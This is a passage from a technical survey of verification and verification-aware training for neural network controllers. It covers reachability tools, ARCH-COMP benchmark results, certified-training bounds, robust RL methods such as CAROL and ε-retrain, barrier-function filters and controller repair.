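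The estimate for the largest grid is less reliable. Its stated margin of error is 2.6 percentage points, more than three times the estimate. The classifier was wrong in 1.6% of the validation cases and accepted only about 13% of the random hidden states. If its errors are spread evenly over random states, more than a tenth of the states that RNN-ProVe counted could be impossible. The method has so far been limited to tasks with discrete states and actions.

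### Branch and bound on the whole loop

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies branch and bound to many steps at once. Its algorithm, CLIPPER, represents a run as one long network that alternates between the controller and the equations of motion. It bounds each nonlinear term in the equations above and below with linear functions, so it can propagate CROWN-style linear bounds through the whole network.

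CLIPPER first computes quick box bounds at each step. Where these are too loose, it uses the chained bounds, which keep the links between variables from one step to the next. If the bounds still fail to prove the rule, it splits the range of a state variable at any time step or the range of a neuron's input. It uses gradients to estimate which split would improve the bound most.

The tests used 12 tasks from the 2025 ARCH-COMP competition, converted from continuous motion to discrete steps. CLIPPER solved ten, CORA eight, the fast interval-based tool immrax seven, and three other tools four each. In four of the ten tasks CLIPPER solved, the safety or goal rule was false, and a tool counted as successful if it computed the reachable sets. CLIPPER proved the rule in six of the eight tasks where it was true.

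CLIPPER verified a cruise control with six state variables over 50 steps in half a second, while the next fastest tool took ten seconds. It needed 14.6 seconds for an aircraft with 12 state variables over 20 steps, where CORA got no result. But CORA was about six times faster on a unicycle (13 seconds against 79), probably because of the wrapping effect. The vehicle turns, which rotates the set of possible states, and CLIPPER reports that set as an axis-aligned box at each step.

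When Akinwande and colleagues allowed cuts in the middle of a run, the final sets were 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than when they allowed cuts only in the starting region, with 96 pieces in both cases. Neither CLIPPER nor any other tool solved a 12-variable quadrotor problem over 50 steps or a spacecraft docking task.

### The 2026 competition

The latest ARCH-COMP report on neural controllers dates from July 2026. Four tools worked on the same 12 benchmarks as the year before. The organisers define the benchmarks in continuous time, whereas the CLIPPER tests used discrete-time versions. The organisers use the event to survey what is possible and do not rank the tools.

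Of 23 instances, CORA proved the rule in 14, found violations in seven, and left two undecided. Nineteen of the 23 took less than ten seconds each. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA took 33 seconds to verify five seconds of the quadrotor's flight. Only six of the quadrotor's 12 variables were uncertain at the start, because its angles and rotation rates all began at exactly zero.

Two other results show how quickly the difficulty rises. CORA verified a cart-pole controller only after the team shrank each side of the starting region to 40% of its original length, leaving 2.6% of the volume, and the proof still took 227 seconds. On the spacecraft docking task, the simulated runs looked stable, but the computed set grew out of control and the result after 95 seconds was "unknown". The docking system has only four state variables, but its starting region is wide, at 36 metres in each direction,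 and its controller has 512 hidden units, so the number of variables alone is a poor guide to difficulty.

According to Nath and colleagues, set-based verification of a closed loop works only for controllers with a few hundred neurons, while modern motion planners that generate whole paths can have millions. They therefore sample a path from the large planner, hold it fixed, and train a network of at most 100 neurons to follow it. They then verify only the small network and the system's motion. Their examples include a quadrotor with 12 state variables. The robot can use only stored paths that have already passed the check, so the guarantee does not extend to new paths from the planner.

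### Statistical reachability

Statistical methods can handle larger systems, but their results are not certain. *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) tests one on a simulated race in which a drone has to overtake an opponent before a gate. The two drones together have 12 state variables, so dividing the range of each variable into only ten parts would give a trillion cells.

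The method draws pairs of nearby starting states, simulates both with the same control inputs, and records how far apart the two runs get at each step. The largest distance serves as a safety margin. If a simulated run stays further than this from every danger and from the edge of the goal, the method certifies the nearby starting states too. The number of pairs comes from the formula

N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + d),

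where ε is the accepted risk, 1 − β the confidence and d the number of quantities to be fitted. With ε = 0.1, β = 0.001 and d = 1, this is about 158. The number of state variables does not appear in the formula, and the computation took less than a second.

The guarantee is much weaker than its 99.9% confidence suggests. It limits the share of all random draws that are certified but unsafe to 10%, so if the method certifies only a fifth of draws, up to half of the certified ones could be unsafe. With d = 1, the formula covers the distance at a single time step. Covering all 30 steps of a run together would take about 740 pairs, which should still be quick.

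Smith and colleagues point out that the guarantee applies to states from the sampling distribution, while the drone may meet quite different ones in flight. They therefore use the certified region as a guide for choosing between two controllers. In 500 simulated starts, their drone won safely more often than the alternatives. The full calculation took 126 milliseconds per step on average, which is longer than the 100-millisecond step.

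Random runs can also miss failures that require a particular sequence of events. For a rover controller whose worst case they could compute directly, Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs from each grid point with random errors in the position estimate. The simulations missed many unsafe states that the grid method found. The estimates had settled after about a tenth of the runs, so somewhat more runs would have made little difference. Set-based and grid-based methods have the opposite bias, because they assume the worst sequence of errors, however unlikely.

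### Errors in the model of the dynamics

Splitting the sets more finely cannot correct a wrong model. If a car travels at 20 metres per second and the model assumes that it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the modelled car stops within 25 metres, so a verifier can prove that it never hits an obstacle 30 metres ahead. If a wet road halves the braking, the real car needs 50 metres. The verifier's output doesn't change, because its only input is the model's equations.

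The treatment of time can also change the answer. In one competition benchmark, a controller must use a rotating weight to bring a cart on a spring into a target region within five seconds. CORA proved in continuous time that two controllers achieve this. When Akinwande and colleagues replaced the continuous motion with ten steps of half a second, sampled runs indicated that neither controller does. Both results may be correct, because the two sets of equations describe different motions.

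Engineers can widen every box by a measured limit on the model's error, as Shen and Chou suggest, but this worsens all the looseness described above. The measurements also cover only the conditions in which they were taken. Marzari and colleagues list model mismatch and changing conditions among the field's open problems.

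## How the estimates act as penalties, and how training responds

An estimate that works well for checking a finished controller can still make a poor penalty, because training also requires knowing which changes to the weights would lower the estimate. Some methods in the earlier sections provide this information much more directly than others.

### Avoiding a region or acting safely in it

Take a penalty Z(s, θ) that depends on the state s and also on the weights θ, as the unsafe share of the region around s does. Training then maximises

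J(θ) = E[Σ_t (r_t − λ·Z(s_t, θ))].

The weights affect J by determining which states the controller visits and by changing Z in each of those states. The gradient therefore has two terms:

∇J = E[Σ_t G_t·∇log π(a_t | s_t)] − λ·E[Σ_t ∇Z(s_t, θ)].

Here π(a_t | s_t) is the probability of the action the controller took, and G_t is the sum of rewards minus penalties from step t onwards. The visit term, which contains G_t, makes actions more likely if they lead to states with high rewards and low penalties. The direct term, which contains ∇Z, lowers the penalty in the states the controller already visits. DSE's gradient similarly has one part for how likely a path is and another for what happens along it.

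Suppose a robot can take a short route past an obstacle, which earns 1, or a long route, which earns 0.8. It takes the short route with probability p and then pays a penalty of Z = 0.4, the share of states near the obstacle in which it would drive forward. With λ = 1,

J = p·(1 − Z) + (1 − p)·0.8.

The short route is now worth only 0.6, so the visit term lowers p. The direct term lowers Z at a rate proportional to p. If training uses only the visit term, the robot settles on the long route, but it would still drive forward in 40% of the states near the obstacle if something forced it there. With both terms, Z may fall below 0.2, and the short route is then worth more than the long one again. This has to happen before p reaches zero, because the direct term is then zero too.

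The navigation robot's penalty has no useful direct term. If a controller acts unsafely whenever x < θ, for x between 0 and 1, the exact unsafe share is θ, which has a slope of 1. A count of the unsafe states among 100 random ones changes only when θ passes one of those states, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. Drawing more states makes each change smaller, but the slope between changes is still zero. The robot therefore learns mainly to stay out of the region or to leave it quickly. Its actions inside the region may still improve, because the same weights determine what it does at the region's edge. But the missing term may help explain why, with fixed obstacles, the formally measured shares stayed close to those of plain PPO.

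The direct term uses a differentiable bound. Let u(θ) be an upper bound on how far the forbidden action's score can exceed the best other score anywhere in the region. Adding max(u, 0) to the loss gives a gradient whenever the bound allows a violation, even if the violation is too rare to show up in a sample and the robot never enters the region. But u may be positive only because the bound is loose, in which case training penalizes a controller that was already safe.

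| Method | Where the estimate enters | How training gets the direct term |
|---|---|---|
| Share penalty, CROP | Reward | It doesn't |
| C3 | Reward | It doesn't |
| Reachable sets of Wang and colleagues | Loss | From two slightly different controllers |
| DSE | Loss | From sampled paths and their probabilities |
| CROWN reachable sets, VSRL, SPVT | Loss | By backpropagation through the bounds |
| Certificates | Loss | By backpropagation through V and the dynamics |

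### When more information made the penalty worse

A penalty in the reward can also target the unsafe action itself. Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, do this with a program called Reintrainer. It trains for a few rounds, runs a verifier, adjusts the penalty to the verifier's results and repeats until it has proved every safety property. When the controller breaks a rule, three quantities can determine the size of the penalty:

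- **Distance** measures how deep the state lies inside the region where the rule applies. On a region from 0 to 1, it is 0 at the edges and 1 in the middle, so a state at 0.25 scores 0.5.
- **Density** measures how strongly the network's output reacts to each input near the edges of the region. If the output is three times as sensitive at the upper edge, the "middle" moves to 0.75 and the state at 0.25 scores only 0.33.
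- **Gap** measures how far the controller is from obeying the rule. If the rule limits a torque to 1 and the verifier can prove only a limit of 1.4, the gap is 0.4. The program multiplies the penalty by 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), which falls towards 0.5 as the gap closes.

They compared the variants on the pendulum, where the rule forbids large torques near the upright position. Each figure below is the average reward over 20 training runs, and higher (less negative) is better.

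| Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|
| None | −146.5 ± 7.4 |
| Fixed, 2 per violation | −153.7 ± 6.9 |
| Sum of distances in each variable | −152.9 ± 10.6 |
| Normalised overall distance | −148.6 ± 10.4 |
| The same, with density | −151.9 ± 9.7 |
| The same, with density and gap | −144.8 ± 9.6 |

Adding density lowered the average reward. Yang and colleagues suggest this was because the network started learning after 10,000 steps and was good by 17,000, so the early density values described an untrained network. But the drop is only about as large as its standard error, so it could be chance. The complete method's lead over training without a penalty could also be chance. Its nine-point lead over the fixed penalty is much more convincing.

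The experiment shows how much each penalty reduces reward but not how much it improves safety, because ordinary training already satisfied the pendulum rule in the main experiments. In those experiments, Reintrainer's final controllers provably obeyed their rules on all six tasks, including mountain car, cart-pole and the cart with a rotating weight, where ordinary training failed. The extra verification slowed training, which took 878 seconds instead of 197 on mountain car.

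### Choosing the weight

Suppose training could produce any of three controllers:

- A earns 10 and has an unsafe share of 5%.
- B earns 6.5 and has an unsafe share of 2%.
- C earns 5 and has an unsafe share of 0.

With a penalty of λ times the share, A has the best total for λ below 100 and C for λ above 100. B does not have the best total at any weight, even if it is the compromise an engineer would want. Near λ = 100, a small change in the weight can switch the result between A and C.

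Lagrangian methods adjust the weight during training instead. After each round they set

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(D − d)),

where D is the estimated danger, d is the permitted limit and η is a step size. The weight rises as long as the controller exceeds the limit and falls once it is below. The engineer now has to choose d, which is usually easier to interpret than λ, but a very low limit can leave a controller that never learns its task. The robots that stood still in the Verona experiments are an example.

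The choice of weight also affects comparisons between methods. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) examined image classifiers whose training loss combines ordinary error with a bound on the worst error. Researchers had usually reported one setting per method, often without saying how they chose it. Kaulen and colleagues searched for the whole curve of best trade-offs between accuracy on clean images and provable accuracy. They found that many published settings were poorly tuned, that recent progress was smaller than reported, and that no method was best everywhere on the curve. Most of the controller experiments in the earlier sections also compare methods at a single weight or limit, so their rankings might change at a different one.

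No finite weight guarantees safety. Training stops lowering the danger when a further reduction would lower the reward by more than it lowers the penalty, and this can happen while the danger is still well above zero. A constraint on the average has a similar weakness, as Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*. A limit of one collision per 100 runs allows a robot that collides every time in one room out of 100. And if D comes from samples or from a model of the system, the controller may be unsafe even when D is zero. The check after training is therefore still necessary, and any further training invalidates its result.

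### Safer, or only easier to bound

For x between 0 and 1, a network that computes ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x) gives the same output as one that computes ReLU(x). The interval rules bound the first network's output by [−2, 3] and the second's by [0, 1]. A penalty on the interval's width would push training from the first network towards the second, and the penalty would fall from 5 to 1 while the controller's actions stayed the same.

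This is useful if someone has to verify the controller later. In the unicycle experiment with the volume term, for example, the bounds shrank while the vehicle drove almost as before. But the penalty does harm when it also suppresses reactions the controller needs. The easiest controller to bound ignores its sensors and always takes the same action, which may be dangerous. A robot that always drives straight ahead has perfectly tight bounds on its action, but it will hit any wall in its path.

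To tell whether training made a controller safer or only easier to verify, one can compare the trained controllers using a method that doesn't share the training bounds, such as simulation or a much tighter verifier. If the bound improves but the simulated failure rate doesn't, the controller has probably only become easier to verify. Simulation can't distinguish the two effects if failures are too rare to appear in the runs.

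### Why tighter bounds can train worse

For image classifiers, tighter bounds often make training worse, even though they penalize the network for fewer errors it can't make. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) compared plain intervals, CROWN and a mixture of the two. The figures are the percentages of test images on which the classifier is provably correct despite small changes to the image.

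| Bounds used in training | Tightness score | Ordinary gradient | Smoothed, without gradients | Smoothed, with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.55 | 91.23 | 87.02 | 90.46 |
| Intervals, then CROWN | 1.68 | 88.76 | 90.23 | 90.71 |
| CROWN | 2.93 | 90.04 | 91.53 | 91.88 |

With ordinary gradients, the loosest bounds gave the best result. The usual explanation is that tighter bounds make the loss harder to minimise. Balauca and colleagues illustrate this with a single neuron, y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is the weight to be trained. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below by its input if the upper end of the input range is further from zero than the lower end, and by zero otherwise. The lower bound on y is therefore w for w > 0 but 1 for w ≤ 0. Training to lower this bound from w = 0.5 moves w towards zero and then past it, onto a plateau where the bound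 is 1 and the gradient is zero.

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) measured such effects on a network that classifies handwritten digits. CROWN's bounds jumped more often than the others as the weights changed, because of this switch between lower lines. Zonotope bounds had no jumps, but from early in training they were highly sensitive to small changes in the weights, which creates many poor local minima where training can get stuck. Interval bounds change smoothly.

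Balauca and colleagues removed the jumps by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights. In the one-neuron example, normally distributed changes with a standard deviation of 0.5 turn the jump into a smooth valley with its lowest point near w = 0.26, and when w is below zero, the gradient now leads back towards that point. With this smoothing, CROWN did better than intervals in both versions of the method. One version only evaluates the loss at the changed weights, so it also works with bounds that have no gradient. The other averages gradients and is up to 40 times faster. The size of the random changes has to be chosen carefully, because on one small network a standard deviation of 0.000001 hardly changed the loss, 0.00005 removed the poor local minimum, and 0.0005 made the loss almost completely flat.

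Smoothing has not replaced intervals so far. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) places intervals at the core of all recent leading training methods, and Kaulen and colleagues also report that they give the best results. However, the leading methods weaken the bounds' guarantee during training. SABR passes only a small box around a difficult input through the network, and MTL-IBP mixes the interval loss with the loss on a single difficult input. A tighter verifier then checks the finished network. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes the same combination of intervals in training and tighter bounds inside branch and bound. Similarly, the Verona group trained its robot on samples and verified it with ProVe.

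It's unclear how far this carries over to controllers. A classifier passes each box through the network once, but a controller's boxes go through the loop many times, so the looseness can compound. Intervals can also push feedback in the wrong direction, as in the one-variable example x' = x + u. CROWN worked well for the unicycle and for VSRL, so its jumps evidently don't rule out good results. Comparing the same controller trained with intervals, CROWN and smoothed CROWN would help answer the question.

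### Training on sets of sensor readings

Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, penalise how much the controller's action can change when its sensors are slightly wrong. If each reading may be off by up to ρ, the possible readings form a small zonotope around the true state. Passing it through the network gives a zonotope of possible actions. Its centre gets the ordinary reinforcement-learning gradient, and its size gets the penalty

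(η/ρ)·ln(diameter),

where η is the weight. If the action is c + 0.3ε₁ − 0.1ε₂, the diameter is 2·(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.8. The gradient of the logarithm has size 2.5 for both coefficients and pushes both towards zero, so the possible actions move closer to c. A variant of the method also passes the set through the critic, a second network that predicts future reward, and penalises the spread of its predictions.

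The logarithm has no lower limit, so the penalty keeps rewarding smaller sets, however small they already are. Only the ordinary gradient keeps the controller from ignoring its sensors. The penalty measures sensitivity and has no term for obstacles or failure states. Sensitivity is not itself dangerous, though it makes a controller harder to verify.

Wendl and colleagues tested the method on a navigation task, an inverted pendulum and two simplified quadrotors. They used reachable sets to compute a lower bound on each controller's worst-case reward. Their controllers remained verifiable under sensor errors up to nine times larger than ordinary controllers could tolerate. Training against deliberately chosen bad readings, the usual alternative, made controllers robust to those readings but didn't improve the guaranteed reward.

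The gain holds across several verifiers. On the navigation task, CORA verified the set-trained controller about 200 times as fast as the ordinary one, much as in the ARCH-COMP benchmark, and CROWN-Reach was about six times as fast. Two other tools could not verify the ordinary controller but did verify the set-trained one, though one of them took over half an hour.

Controllers trained with a penalty were more cautious. A quadrotor trained with the penalty on its action set flew more slowly and reached its goal later, and with small sensor errors its guaranteed reward was lower than the ordinary controller's. Penalising the critic's predictions as well recovered some of that reward. Ten rounds of training on the navigation task took 2.4 seconds with the ordinary method, 4.4 with the penalty on actions alone and 12.4 with the penalty on the critic.

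### A bound on the reward: CAROL

*Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) presents CAROL, which trains a controller on a lower bound on its total reward over several steps. CAROL learns a model of the environment during training, so nobody has to supply the dynamics. From a sampled starting state, it widens the observation to cover every permitted sensor error, then uses interval rules to propagate the result through the controller and the model. It also widens each next state to allow for errors in the learned model.

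In the paper's example, the state starts at 1, the controller's action equals the observed state, and the next state is the old state plus the action, plus noise that averages zero. The reward at each step is the state plus the action, and observations may be off by 0.5:

1. The observed state lies in [0.5, 1.5], so the action does too. The reward and the next state both lie in [1.5, 2.5], apart from the noise.
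2. The observed state now lies in [1, 3], and so does the action. The reward lies in [2.5, 5.5].

The total lies between 4 and 8. With perfect observations it would be 6, so sensor errors can lower it by at most 2. If this difference exceeds a chosen limit, CAROL penalises it using a Lagrangian weight. CAROL assumes the worst possible sensor errors but averages over the noise.

Training uses intervals, and the final check uses CROWN. This combination has worked best for image classifiers. The tests covered four simulated walking and running robots. MBPO is the same learning algorithm without the bound, and "attacked" means an adversary distorts the observations.

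| Robot | MBPO, normal | MBPO, attacked | CAROL, normal | CAROL, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,246 | 2,874 | 3,290 | 3,201 |
| Ant | 4,052 | 406 | 5,697 | 5,362 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,706 | 2,315 | 5,822 | 3,962 |
| Walker2d | 3,816 | 3,617 | 3,784 | 3,774 |

Normal reward was clearly lower only on HalfCheetah, where results varied a lot. CAROL's guaranteed rewards were also higher than those of two other robust methods, which limit the effect of sensor errors on only one decision at a time.

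The guarantees are narrow. They allow sensor errors of 1/255, 13 to 19 times smaller than the errors used in training. Even with errors this small, the bounds were poor by 10 steps for Ant and by 20 for HalfCheetah, while a full episode lasts up to 1,000. The allowance for model error also holds with only 90% probability at each step. If these errors are independent, it holds throughout ten steps only 35% of the time. The theorem subtracts a correction for this, but the plotted guarantees do not include it.

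### Practising where the controller failed

A penalty that teaches a robot to avoid dangerous regions also reduces its practice there. *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (Marzari, Liu and colleagues, 2024) counteracts this by starting some training episodes in places where the robot previously failed. After each violation, the method draws a small box around the preceding state and merges it with similar boxes, much as CROP does. Each new episode starts inside one of these boxes with probability ε and at an ordinary starting state otherwise. ε shrinks during training, so later episodes start mostly at ordinary states. The method needs a simulator that can be reset to any state.

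The researchers added this to PPO and to TRPO, an older, related algorithm, with and without a Lagrangian penalty, and ran each combination 50 times. The table gives the fraction of training steps in which the Lagrangian versions exceeded their limit.

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Power grid | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian PPO | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| The same with ε-retrain | 0.04 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
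| Lagrangian TRPO | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| The same with ε-retrain | 0.25 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

The two running robots, whose rule was a speed limit, improved most. They also had lower rewards than the plain Lagrangian versions. Marzari and colleagues attribute this to less exploration, since breaking the limit early in training lets a robot discover better ways to run. On the power grid, violations became more frequent because many more episodes started with the grid already unstable, but the controllers managed the grid better by the end.

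For the navigation robot, a verifier measured the unsafe share in three of the collected regions. The share was lower with ε-retrain in ten of twelve comparisons. In the worst region, adding ε-retrain lowered it from 0.59% to 0.22% for plain PPO but raised it from 0.8% to 1% for plain TRPO. The verifier was used only to measure the result, whereas Teuber and colleagues use theirs to select the starting states, which can uncover regions where the controller has not yet failed.

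### Correcting actions at run time

The list of unsafe regions can also restrict the robot while it drives, without changing the network. Marzari, Trotti and colleagues collect states that led to collisions, list the unsafe boxes around them by random sampling, and build a control barrier function from the result. This is a function h that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. For a robot at position p and an obstacle at position o,

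h = ‖p − o‖² − d²,

where d is a safety distance that depends on the listed regions. The robot may only take actions for which

dh/dt + α·h ≥ 0,

so h may fall quickly when it is large but must stop falling when it reaches zero. If the network proposes an action that breaks this condition, a small optimisation problem finds a corrected one.

If d = 0.5 metres and α = 1 per second, h is 0.75 when the robot is one metre from the obstacle. Driving straight at the obstacle from there at speed v changes h at an initial rate of −2v, so the speed limit is 0.375 metres per second. The limit falls to about 0.09 metres per second at 0.6 metres and to zero at 0.5 metres.

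Marzari, Trotti and colleagues tested this on a simulated TurtleBot3 and water-monitoring boat, then on a real robot. They report no safety violations at deployment and better navigation. These tests don't prove the robot is safe, because the listed regions come from samples, the robot has to detect the obstacle, and a later collision may be unavoidable even from a state where the network's next action is acceptable. A filter can also hide a poor controller. If it has to intervene constantly, the robot may be safe but rarely reach its goal.

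### Repairing the trained controller

Kresse and colleagues compared repairing a controller with training it further. In their cruise-control task, a car must avoid hitting a slower one in front. When ReachECO was given in advance the states from which a collision is unavoidable, it repaired and verified all five controllers in about 2 seconds each, changing the action in 8% of their cells. Further training on the failures the verifier had found took 25 seconds and changed 97%. Both methods produced proofs of safety.

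Given only a definition of what counts as a crash, and with full braking as the only possible correction, ReachECO repaired the controller in 19 seconds. A rival method that trained the network for another 200,000 steps produced no controller that was safe in every test. After ReachECO's repairs, the average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, presumably because crashes had been lowering it.

Remembering the states from which no action can prevent a crash saves most of the repair time. On a smaller version of the task, repair took 29 seconds when the program remembered these states and 163 seconds when it had to rediscover them repeatedly. Longer horizons still require deep searches, and the tasks have few state variables.

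In the driving task, it is unclear whether the repair made the car safer. The original controller had no accidents in 1,000 simulated runs, but the reachable sets allowed a violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds and obtained a proof. The simulated runs almost never visited several of those cells, so the changes may have removed a rare failure or only worked around a loose bound.
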